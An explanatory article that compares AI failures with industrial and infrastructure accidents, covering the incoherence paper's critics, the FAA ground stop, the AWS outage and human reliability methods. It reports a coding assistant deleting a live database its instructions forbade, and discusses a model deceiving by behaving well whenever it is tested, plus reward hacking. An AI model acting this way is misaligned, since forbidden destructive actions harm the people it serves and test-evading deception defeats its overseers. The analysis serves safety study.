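The Brier score distinguishes a repeated mistake from scattered ones, but it still depends on how often the model is right. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, while one that is right 90% of the time and scatters its other answers evenly scores 0.93. The paper's main results for multiple-choice questions use a different measure, based on logarithms of the probabilities, and show the same general pattern.

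For the programming problems, the team recorded which software tests each solution passed. Each test has only two outcomes, so the formula above applies to each one. Across many tests, incoherence is roughly the chance that a model that failed a test would pass it on another run, which suggests whether trying again would help. But if a model wrote 30 completely different programs that all failed the same tests, its incoherence would be 0.

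### Larger models

The results for larger models are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their incoherence stayed the same or rose, although this trend was noisy. Larger versions of Google's Gemma 3 also tended to be more incoherent on the hardest questions, while Meta's Llama 3 was an exception on general knowledge.

In another experiment, the team trained tiny models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so a greater share of the larger models' remaining error was erratic. These models had at most 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than commercial models have.

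The paper also draws on an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. The survey recorded only the opinions of these 11 people, so it is not evidence of how AI systems fail.

### Criticism and replies

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the paper's definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. By the paper's definition, its incoherence is almost 1, yet it rarely errs. RobertM sees no reason to rule out that such a model would pursue a harmful goal.

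Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this would still be a much better position, since any unintended goal would change from one run to the next. He apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he revised, but he defended the paper. In the same discussion, another member of the team agreed that "coherence" had confused people and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

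RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about model size. RobertM says that in most experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein says that greater intelligence went with more incoherence in two of three settings, but those two are the survey and the tiny models. The tests on actual language models support the weaker conclusion that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its errors more consistent.

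RobertM also points out that a small model can be biased because it lacks ability rather than because it has a different goal. The same is true of the programming tests, where a problem that is too hard produces the same failure every time. The level of bias therefore doesn't show whether a model has a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein says that a model's deception would appear as bias because the model would consistently achieve an outcome its developers didn't want. That is right if the model acts on its goal during the test, but if it behaves well whenever it is tested, neither bias nor variance will reveal the deception.

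Variation isn't always a mistake. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in a game often involves chance. A good poker player, for example, bluffs at random because a predictable player is easy to beat. Hägele and colleagues mostly avoided mistaking useful variation for error by choosing tasks with clear right answers, but this makes their results harder to apply to work where several approaches are reasonable.

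The finding about longer reasoning has held up better, though its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer reasoning and incoherence go together, but argues that a long argument can plausibly lead to more of the available answers than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions, and comparing runs of the same question wouldn't remove it.

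Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, worries about a model that stays consistent while its answers gradually stop matching reality. A fixed set of test questions could miss this if the world had changed but the expected answers hadn't. The gap she describes is real, though she has a commercial interest as the founder of VeracIQ, a method for detecting such drift.

### Deleted data and the size of the harm

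Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They therefore want researchers to give relatively more attention to reward hacking and badly specified goals. They chose tasks where they believed the goal was well specified, so their experiments can't show how common those problems are.

In 2025, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database. Its instructions had forbidden this, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Hägele and colleagues cite a news report of the deletion as an example of AI failing in a way that seems random and serves no coherent goal. One incident can't establish that the failure was random. Researchers would have to repeat the same session many times to see whether the assistant usually left the database alone.

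The instruction didn't protect the database because it was only text for the model to read, and the assistant must have had access that let it delete live data. If it had worked on a copy, or had read-only access to the original, the same command would have done little or no harm. A backup can also limit the damage, provided the assistant can't delete it with the same access.

The incoherence score does not account for this difference in severity. Running an agent again may fix a wrong answer, but it won't restore a deleted database. Suppose an agent deletes a database in one of every 10,000 sessions. Its incoherence on the task of not deleting the database is 0.9999, and a test with 30 runs would have a 0.3% chance of including a deletion. A company that ran 100,000 sessions a year should still expect about ten deletions.

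Rabanser and colleagues measure severity, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good average behaviour can't hide a rare disaster. But their scale is coarse, since the most serious violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. Losing a company's only copy of its records could easily be thousands of times worse than a minor violation.

Software could reduce the risk by asking several separate runs to approve a destructive command before carrying it out. If each of five runs approved 1% of harmful commands, and their mistakes were independent, all five would approve one harmful command in 10 billion. The real protection would be much weaker, because METR's data show that runs of the same model on the same task tend to agree.

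Erratic errors have one advantage over a consistent wrong goal, which is that separate runs are less likely to work towards the same harmful end. The damage therefore tends to come from individual accidents rather than from a plan that builds over time. How bad an accident can be depends mostly on what the agent controls. In an example from Hägele and colleagues, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

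## How small faults grow into large accidents

A fault in a minor part can do great harm if important parts depend on it. Safety researchers have disagreed for decades about whether good design and management can always stop such a fault from spreading.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow took a pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). One of his main examples was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

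Perrow argued that two features make such accidents unavoidable in the long run. The first is interactive complexity, which means parts can affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means trouble spreads faster than people can step in. Tightly coupled systems have little slack, and their steps must happen in a fixed order.

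A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture rarely disrupts a laboratory. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers know what to watch. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and its operators may have only minutes to understand a combination of small faults that nobody anticipated. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design. He didn't mean that they are common, and he thought most accidents had simpler causes.

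Tight coupling and complexity require conflicting styles of management. A tightly coupled system needs strict central rules because there is no time for discussion, but if it is also complex, it needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, because no rule covers the unexpected. Adding safety devices doesn't always help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

A large AI training run is tightly coupled, because one bad GPU can spoil the update for every replica. But engineers can stop the run and go back to a checkpoint without hurting anyone, which they can't do with a power grid.

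Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, and almost any system looks complex after an accident. The theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen.

### High-reliability organisations

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, a nuclear power plant and the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system. All did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, and the researchers called them high-reliability organisations.

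On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop flight operations. Orders follow rank in routine work, but in an emergency the decision passes to whoever understands the problem best. This is an answer to Perrow's dilemma, because one organisation can switch between centralised and decentralised control. Staff also check one another's work, rehearse for rare events and report small mistakes, which managers treat as warnings.

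But the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so its studies can't show whether organisations that had disasters followed the same practices. A good record can also be luck. A system with a 1% chance of disaster each year has an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without one.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many close calls behind a safety record that looked excellent, and safety measures had caused some of them. In 1968, a B-52 carrying nuclear bombs crashed near a radar base in Greenland. The plane was watching the base so that commanders who lost contact with it could tell a broken link from a Soviet attack. If the plane had hit the base, commanders would have lost contact with both, which would have looked like an attack.

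### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both sides confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. A system of reliable parts can still be unsafe, because the danger may lie in how the parts work together.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Every system must stay within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. People and software enforce these limits by giving commands and watching the results, and each relies on a model of what the system is doing. If that model is wrong, they can give a dangerous command, leave out a necessary one, act at the wrong time or stop too soon. Other accounts put more weight on failed defences, such as the Swiss cheese model, in which accidents happen when holes in successive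 barriers line up.

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that sensors in the landing legs sent a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software took it for a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, but the software followed its requirements, which didn't mention them.

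Leveson's approach is most useful for identifying hazards before an accident. It is weaker at explaining accidents afterwards, because in hindsight almost any accident can count as inadequate control. Perrow's approach has a similar weakness.

### Therac-25 and Ariane 5

Two well-known software accidents came from assumptions that had been harmless in earlier machines.

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. It could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. In some of the accidents, the operator had selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software treated the entry as final once the cursor reached the end of the form, so it applied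 only part of the correction, and the patient got the strong beam with no target in the way.

The Therac-20 had the same bug as its successor, the Therac-25, but separate hardware prevented an overdose. The designers of the Therac-25 removed much of that hardware and relied on the software, which seemed to have a good record.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The engineers had assumed the number would never get that high, which was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster. The calculation had no use after lift-off, but it kept running and failed on the backup guidance computer, then moments later on the main one, which ran the same code. The main computer then sent out diagnostic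 data, which the flight computer read as real measurements, and the rocket swerved.

A developer makes a similar assumption if they test an AI model with one set of tools and a customer then connects it to different ones.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The FAA stopped departures across the United States from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026. According to the agency's account in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilised old equipment on its telecommunications network. That is only 200 to 250 attempts per second, which modern network equipment should handle easily. The flood of attempts disrupted radar feeds and radio links at 17 of the 22 regional centres that control high-altitude traffic. The network recovered after L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked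 two sites, one in El Dorado, Arkansas, and one in Amarillo, Texas.

FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that an L3Harris technician had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado on 21 October, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. When the technician tried again on 13 November, he didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which prevented the router from configuring itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through", in Bedford's words, and this set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. The flood spread across the network. These findings are still preliminary.

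A setting on the new device seems to have contributed to the failure. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* describes it as multicasting, which sends one message to many recipients, and says it was unnecessary but on by default. After the flood of network traffic, the FAA turned off a broadcast function on the routers where the trouble began and on about 60 similar ones.

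The parties disagree on the cause. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, and wants the router manufacturer to change its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose Juniper business made the new device, replies that the device worked as configured. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that HPE doesn't consider the device a router and denies making the router that needs new software.

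Cisco made the older routers. According to *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, Cisco concluded from its own analysis that L3Harris had misplaced devices with the broadcast feature, which belonged at the centre of the network rather than at an outlying site like El Dorado. Cisco also found that L3Harris had prolonged the trouble by detecting it late.

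KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that "this was our vendor's error", though he admitted that the FAA should have supervised L3Harris more closely. Bedford blamed a bad installation and, in testimony that Burke quotes, a "design flaw" that nobody noticed until three elements combined.

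Most of these accounts could be true at once. By Bedford's account, the flood would probably not have happened if the fibre had been sound, if the technician had stopped or if the broadcast function had been off. Each party has a reason to stress a cause that is someone else's responsibility, and the FAA is also asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise. The main factual dispute is whether the two makes of equipment are incompatible. If they are, the network may stay vulnerable until the software changes, but if L3Harris configured and placed the device wrongly, correcting those mistakes may be enough.

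None of these accounts explains the router malfunction in Amarillo, Texas, very well. That router had been installed a few weeks earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026). One technician's decision in Arkansas can't be the whole explanation unless the flood from El Dorado also caused the Amarillo malfunction.

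Technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose a hidden line fault and an unsuitable backup each occur independently at 5% of sites, and every site has the risky setting. One site in 400 would then have all three. The chance of completing 68 installations without trouble would be 84%, but about nine of the more than 3,600 conversions that FedScoop says are planned would be dangerous.

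The failure looks avoidable, even though Bedford's three elements resemble one of Perrow's normal accidents. The first failed installation was the kind of warning that high-reliability organisations are supposed to act on. The network's owner had also seen a similar problem in November 2009, when a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted air traffic. The FAA found that a system for detecting overloaded routers had failed. Bedford doesn't think the safeguards adopted after that outage have been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

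The case fits Leveson's view especially well because the people in control had a wrong model of the network and too little monitoring to correct it. Duffy said his department had expected work at El Dorado to have little or no effect on national airspace, which is why it allowed the work on a busy Friday afternoon.

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when departures were stopped, and all landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, and the stop kept more aircraft from adding to controllers' workload. The network was tightly coupled, but air traffic had enough slack for people to deal with the failure.

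The number of flights cancelled because of the stop is uncertain. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, including 9,082 by major airlines, but said the stop had not directly caused all of them. The flight-tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Any estimate of the stop's effect would have to subtract the cancellations expected on a similar Friday.

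### The AWS failure of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had a large failure in October 2025 without anyone installing anything. In its published account, Amazon traced the failure to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that turns names into numerical addresses.

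The list of addresses changes constantly, so Amazon had automated the updates. One program wrote plans for the list, and several copies of another program applied them. On 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was the latest, but by the time it applied that plan, a second copy had already applied a newer one, which the slow copy overwrote. The second copy then deleted old plans as part of a routine clean-up, including the one now in use, so DynamoDB's main address in the region had no entries left.

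This was a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which events happen. The Therac-25 had the same kind of error. The clean-up was safe only if no other copy could be that far behind. The automation couldn't repair the empty record, so engineers had to do it by hand.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but full recovery took until the following afternoon. The system that managed AWS's rented servers had lost contact with many of them while DynamoDB was unavailable. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once, which took so long that requests expired and went back into the queue before they could be completed. Engineers had to limit new work and restart parts of the system. Later, an automatic health check kept removing working equipment from service because network settings had not yet reached new servers, so engineers turned off the automatic removal.

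### Retries, backups and hidden dependencies

Programs that get no answer usually try again. This works well when one message goes missing, but it can turn a short overload into a long one. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally gets 800. After a brief fault it falls behind and answers so late that every sender has given up. If each sender makes four attempts, the load becomes:

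800 × 4 = 3,200 requests per second

The server now spends all its time on requests that nobody is waiting for, so the overload can continue after the original fault has gone. Engineers call this a retry storm. Layers of software make it worse. If three layers each make up to four attempts, one user's request can turn into 64:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Common remedies are to wait longer after each failed attempt, vary the waiting time so that senders don't all retry at the same time, and reject excess requests early. AWS's recovery needed a similar limit on incoming work. The ground stop may have involved a different kind of self-reinforcing traffic. Duffy described a "loop of data", which suggests that devices kept passing messages around the network, rather than senders retrying after getting no answer.

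Hidden dependencies make such a flood hard to contain. Duffy's department didn't expect a remote radio site to affect the whole country. Many AWS customers had never chosen to use DynamoDB but relied on services that used it.

A backup can also fail when people need it. If two lines each carry 60% of their capacity, both work until one fails and the other has to carry 120%. A short test with little traffic wouldn't reveal the problem. In the El Dorado case, the Wall Street Journal reported that federal officials asked L3Harris whether it had fully vetted the setup and felt they weren't getting straight answers. No public evidence shows that anyone had tested the copper backup with the new device under such a load.

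The FAA had other recent warnings about its backups. When Newark's controllers lost contact with aircraft for 90 seconds in 2025, an FAA official said the second line "did not kick in like it was designed to do", CBN's *New Details About Newark Airport Snafus, Sec. Duffy Pushes for New Air* reports. In September 2026, one severed cable in New Jersey knocked out both the primary and backup circuits at a radar facility, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026). If a main line and its backup each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, both will be down 0.01% of the time. If the backup instead fails in 20% of the cases when the main line is down, both will be down 0.2% of the time, or 20 times as often.

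Automation can act on a wrong picture of the system long before a person notices. AWS's clean-up program deleted the addresses much faster than an engineer could have reviewed the change. A simple limit, such as refusing to delete the last working address, would have given people time to step in. Similar limits would make sense for an AI agent that can change network settings, especially if other automated systems react to its changes.

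### Did AI-found security flaws cause the November outages?

The ground stop came during a series of outages at Microsoft, several large banks and the US National Security Agency. One popular explanation was that AI tools were finding security flaws so fast that organisations were breaking their systems by rushing to install fixes.

The more patches a company installs, the more likely it is that one will cause a serious outage. NDTV, citing The New York Times, reported that Microsoft released more than 1,400 security updates in October, about ten times its usual number. Suppose each update has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage at a particular company. With 140 updates, the chance of at least one outage is about 1.4%, but with 1,400 it is about 13%. Having less time to test each update would raise the chance further.

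But a plausible mechanism doesn't show what happened in a particular case. To blame AI for an outage, investigators would need to establish that a security patch caused it, that AI had found the flaw, and that an ordinary pace of work would have prevented the mistake. The public evidence varies a lot between the outages:

| Outage | What the organisation or investigators have said | What officials and others infer |
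|---|---|---|
| NSA's classified network | A problem during "scheduled routine maintenance" | Faulty security patches |
| Banks | No detailed public cause | Faulty security patches |
| Microsoft 365 | Server problems, with no sign of malicious activity | Possible strain from rapid patching |
| Air traffic control | A bad router installation and a fibre fault, on preliminary findings | Sometimes grouped with the patching failures |

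The case is strongest for the NSA and the banks. NDTV reports that the NSA's network went down for several days after the agency installed faulty updates. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linking the NSA and bank outages to botched patches. She also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. If that report is accurate, it is stronger evidence than the outside opinions because the information comes from the organisations that had the outages. However, none of these sources is a published technical investigation.

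Other statements were more cautious. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, as saying of the NSA outage, "I suspect that is what occurred here." Warner's statement described what "appears to be happening". Several of the experts Forlini quotes run technology companies, including the security firm Palo Alto Networks. They may well know the problem first-hand, but some also have products to sell.

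The technician at El Dorado was installing hardware as part of a long-running move from copper to fibre, and nothing public suggests that the work was a security patch. His first attempt was more than three weeks before the ground stop. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that officials saw no connection with the Microsoft outage. The Wall Street Journal report calls the outages in this period unrelated.

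Organisations can't avoid the risk by leaving flaws unpatched, because attackers can use AI to find them too. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He hopes there will be fewer patches once companies have fixed the underlying problems in old software. Until then, organisations could install each update on a few machines first, which matters most when thousands of identical machines would otherwise get the same faulty update.

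## What safety research says about human error

In many accidents, someone made an error shortly before the damage began, as the technician in El Dorado did when he forced through the router installation. Psychologists and engineers have studied such errors for decades. The British psychologist James Reason defined error as "the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal", according to *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*. That definition covers several different kinds of failure, and a remedy for one kind may not help with another.

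### Types of human error

Consider a technician at a chemical plant who has to put a pump back into service after maintenance. The written procedure requires her to close the drain valve, open the inlet valve, ask a colleague to check both, and start the pump. If the drain valve is still open when the pump starts, chemicals will pour onto the floor. Reason's categories apply like this:

| Type | What goes wrong | At the pump |
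|---|---|---|
| Slip | The plan is right, but the action doesn't match it | She closes an identical valve next to the drain valve |
| Lapse | Memory fails | The phone rings, and she forgets to close the drain valve |
| Mistake | The action goes as planned, but the plan is wrong | The pressure is low because the drain is open, but she assumes there is air in the pipe and tries to bleed it out |
| Violation | The person knowingly breaks a rule | Her shift is nearly over, so she skips her colleague's check |

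The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen divided work by how much thought it takes. In skill-based performance, people carry out practised actions almost automatically, as when the technician turns a valve. In rule-based performance, they recognise a situation and apply a rule they already know, such as "low pressure means trapped air". If no rule fits, they have to reason from their understanding of the system, which Rasmussen called knowledge-based performance.

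Reason combined the two schemes. Slips and lapses occur in skill-based work, while mistakes can be rule-based or knowledge-based. The technician who bleeds the pipe makes a rule-based mistake, because her rule is sound but doesn't apply here. If the gauges showed a combination she had never seen and she worked out a wrong explanation, the mistake would be knowledge-based.

Telling a technician to be more careful won't do much to prevent slips such as closing the wrong valve, because she already meant to close the right one. Giving the valves different handles would help more. A checklist can prevent lapses, and training can prevent some mistakes. To stop violations, managers have to find out why people break the rule. They may find, for example, that the schedule leaves no time for a required check.

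Whether an error is a slip or a mistake depends on what the person intended, which an investigator can't observe directly. If a technician closed the wrong valve because she believed it was the drain valve, she made a mistake rather than a slip, but the valves would look the same afterwards either way.

### Active and latent failures

Reason also distinguished active failures from latent ones. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes active failures as errors or violations by frontline workers, and latent failures as weaknesses such as poor management decisions or flawed design. At the chemical plant, the open drain valve is the active failure. The latent failures might include the identical valves, a staffing cut that left nobody free to do the check, and a leak alarm that somebody disconnected months ago.

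In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the slices are defences against an accident and the holes are weaknesses, which open, close and move over time. An accident happens when the holes line up. The model encourages investigators to look beyond the last person who touched the equipment. *It is time to talk about people* quotes Reason's premise that "humans are fallible and errors are to be expected, even in the best organizations."

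A common objection is that the picture treats the defences as separate layers. Suppose a plant has three defences and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. Now suppose the plant is short of staff 5% of the time, and each defence then fails half the time. If each defence still fails 10% of the time overall, it must fail about 7.9% of the time when staffing is normal. The chance that all three fail together becomes:

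0.05 × 0.5³ + 0.95 × 0.079³ ≈ 0.0067

That is about once in 150 times, or nearly seven times as often, even though no defence has become less reliable on average. Reason knew that one bad management decision could weaken several defences, but a row of separate slices doesn't show this, or how one defence can weaken another, for example when a reliable alarm leads people to stop looking at the gauges.

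*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classifies the Swiss cheese model as a chain-of-event model and notes that a model's assumptions directly shape what an analysis finds. Like Perrow's and Leveson's theories, the Swiss cheese model can fit almost any accident in hindsight, because every workplace has weaknesses. Investigators also need to know whether the same weaknesses were present on days without an accident.

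### Estimating the chance of an error

Engineers who calculate the risk of an accident at a plant need a number for the technician as well as for the pump. The human error probability is:

human error probability = number of errors / number of attempts

If technicians left the drain valve open in 3 of 1,000 restarts, the probability of that error would be 0.003. Few workplaces have such records, especially for emergencies, so analysts usually estimate the probability with a published method. This is called human reliability analysis.

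One quick method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J.C. Williams proposed in 1985. It has nine general types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and 38 conditions that make errors more likely. The pump restart fits the type in which someone restores a system by following procedures with some checking, which has a nominal error probability of 0.003 according to a review for HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

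The analyst then decides which conditions apply. Each has a maximum factor, and the analyst judges what proportion of the full effect is present:

error probability = nominal value × ((factor − 1) × proportion + 1)

The factor for a shortage of time is 11. If the technician is hurried but not desperate, an analyst might put the proportion at 0.4:

0.003 × ((11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1) = 0.015

She would then make an error about once in 67 restarts instead of once in 333. But the result depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. A proportion of 0.1 would give about one error in 167 restarts, and 0.9 would give about one in 33.

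If several conditions apply, the analyst multiplies their effects. In an example from HSE's review, inexperience, a technique opposite to the usual one and a misjudged risk raise the probability of error from 0.003 to 0.11. The review gives 0.58 as the upper bound of that result, but applying the same factors to its upper bound for the task gives 0.33. Multiplication can produce probabilities above 1. *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, gives an average failure probability of 0.16 for a complex task requiring skill. Severe time pressure would raise that to 1.76, which analysts treat as certain failure.

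The evidence for HEART's factors is uneven. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, assessed about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data. They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions and their factors were fit for purpose, but these included conditions for which they had found no new evidence. They raised the factor for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3, and the factor for high emotional stress from 1.3 to 2. Williams was checking his own method, and his company helped to fund the work, though he and Bell acknowledge the gaps in the evidence.

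### THERP and SPAR-H

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out a more detailed method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). HEART gives one probability for the whole job, while a THERP analyst splits the job into steps and looks up a probability for each. For example, the handbook gives a probability of 0.003 for choosing the wrong control from a group of similar ones on a panel. If the pump restart had three steps with error probabilities of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.001, the total error probability would be about 0.007.

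THERP also allows for dependence between people or steps. Suppose a colleague checking the valves would miss an open one 1% of the time if he worked independently. But he trusts the technician and is in the same hurry. For "high" dependence, THERP replaces his error probability with:

(1 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.505

The chance that both people fail is then 0.007 × 0.505, or about 0.0035. Treating the two failures as independent would give 0.00007, about one-fiftieth of that.

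SPAR-H, another method developed for the NRC, divides work into diagnosis, with a base error rate of 0.01, and action, with a base rate of 0.001. The analyst then adjusts the rate for eight factors, including stress, training, complexity and available time. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, explain that some of these factors can also lower the estimate, whereas HEART's conditions only raise it.

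SPAR-H also has a correction to keep probabilities below 1. If conditions make a diagnosis 200 times harder, simple multiplication would give 2, but the corrected value is:

(0.01 × 200) / (0.01 × (200 − 1) + 1) ≈ 0.67

Restarting the pump is mainly an action, so an analyst using SPAR-H would begin at 0.001, a third of HEART's starting value.

### Tests against real crews

An early test of these methods was fairly encouraging. HSE's review describes a 1997 study in which 30 assessors estimated the probability of error in 30 tasks for which the researchers knew the true probabilities. Ten assessors used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third method. The estimates correlated significantly with the true probabilities, and no method clearly did better than the others.

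Later studies used nuclear power plant simulators, where researchers could watch real crews deal with emergencies. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* describes tests of 14 licensed crews at a simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted, without seeing the results, how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions. The staff who assessed the crews didn't know the predictions.

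In one scenario, a tube burst in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor turns a separate supply of water into steam. The crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. All the crews managed this in the simple version. In a harder version, the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not complete the task as the study required.

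The analysts' estimates for the same action in these scenarios typically differed by a factor of about 100, even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest estimates. In another set of scenarios, where the generators lost their water supply, the difference was closer to a factor of ten. No method was consistently more cautious than the rest, so a regulator can't assume that any of them will give a cautious estimate.

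The most worrying errors occurred on the most difficult actions. In the harder water-supply scenario, crews had to start emergency cooling before the generators ran dry, but false water-level readings hid the signal to begin. Seven of the ten crews with usable results did not start it in time. Most analysts had predicted a high probability of failure, above 0.1, but many of their estimates were still too low.

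The analysts were also too pessimistic about whether the crews would recover. Many used THERP's rule for dependence, which raises the estimated probability of a second failure after a first. But all seven crews recovered and started the cooling before the simulated reactor core was damaged. The NRC study suggests that the analysts paid too little attention to the new information crews receive as an emergency develops.

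The study provides little evidence about error rates on routine tasks. If none of 14 crews fails, the true error probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13. That range is too wide to show whether HEART's estimate of 0.003 for the pump restart is correct.

A follow-up study in the United States was designed to separate the effect of the method from that of the person using it. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes tests with four crews and nine teams of analysts, with two teams using each of the four main methods. For most actions, estimates from teams using the same method differed by a factor of about ten or less. Many teams underestimated the hardest action, which all four crews failed.

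Much of the disagreement came from choices the methods leave to the analyst, such as how finely to divide a task, how long each step takes and whether to assume the crew will notice and correct an error. Liao and colleagues think the estimates may have been more consistent than those in the Norwegian study partly because the analysts could visit the plant and some had learned from the earlier results.

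These methods seem better at showing which parts of a job are difficult than at giving a precise error rate. Teams in the US study mostly ranked the actions in the right order. But if one analyst put a person's error probability at 0.001 and another put it at 0.1, a machine that fails once in 100 attempts would look ten times worse than the person by the first estimate and ten times better by the second.

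Another weakness, noted in *Human Reliability Analysis* (French, 2009), is that no method combines everything researchers know about how individuals, teams and organisations behave. The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, partly fills this gap by treating coordination between teams as one of five basic functions, along with detection, understanding, decision-making and action. The NRC has also paid PNNL, a US national laboratory, to examine the technical basis for how this method adjusts error probabilities for different conditions.

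### The claim that people cause 94% of crashes

Headline figures give a share of accidents instead of an error rate, which avoids these difficulties. The best known is the claim that human error causes 94% of road crashes. It comes from a survey by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose researchers went to crash scenes between 2005 and 2007, often before the police had cleared them.

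The researchers normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the collision. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) uses a sample of 5,470 crashes to represent about 2.19 million across the country. The critical reason was assigned to:

- the driver in 94% of crashes, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points
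- the vehicle in 2%
- the road or weather in 2%
- an unknown source in 2%

NHTSA warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". It is often only the last failure in a chain of events, and it doesn't establish who was at fault.

Suppose a driver with worn tyres enters a badly designed bend slightly too fast in the rain and slides off the road. A better road, better tyres or a slower speed might each have prevented the crash. But researchers normally assign each crash only one critical reason, and they would be likely to choose the driver's speed because it came last. This helps to explain why they chose road design in only about 1,000 of the 2.19 million crashes, since a bend exists long before the driver arrives and its design is rarely the last thing to go wrong.

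The survey was also poorly suited to finding faults inside vehicles. Researchers did not inspect the vehicles in detail and mostly looked at the outside, so they tended to find visible problems such as bad tyres. NHTSA cautions that the results may not represent the role of internal faults. A brief software malfunction would have been very hard to find this way.

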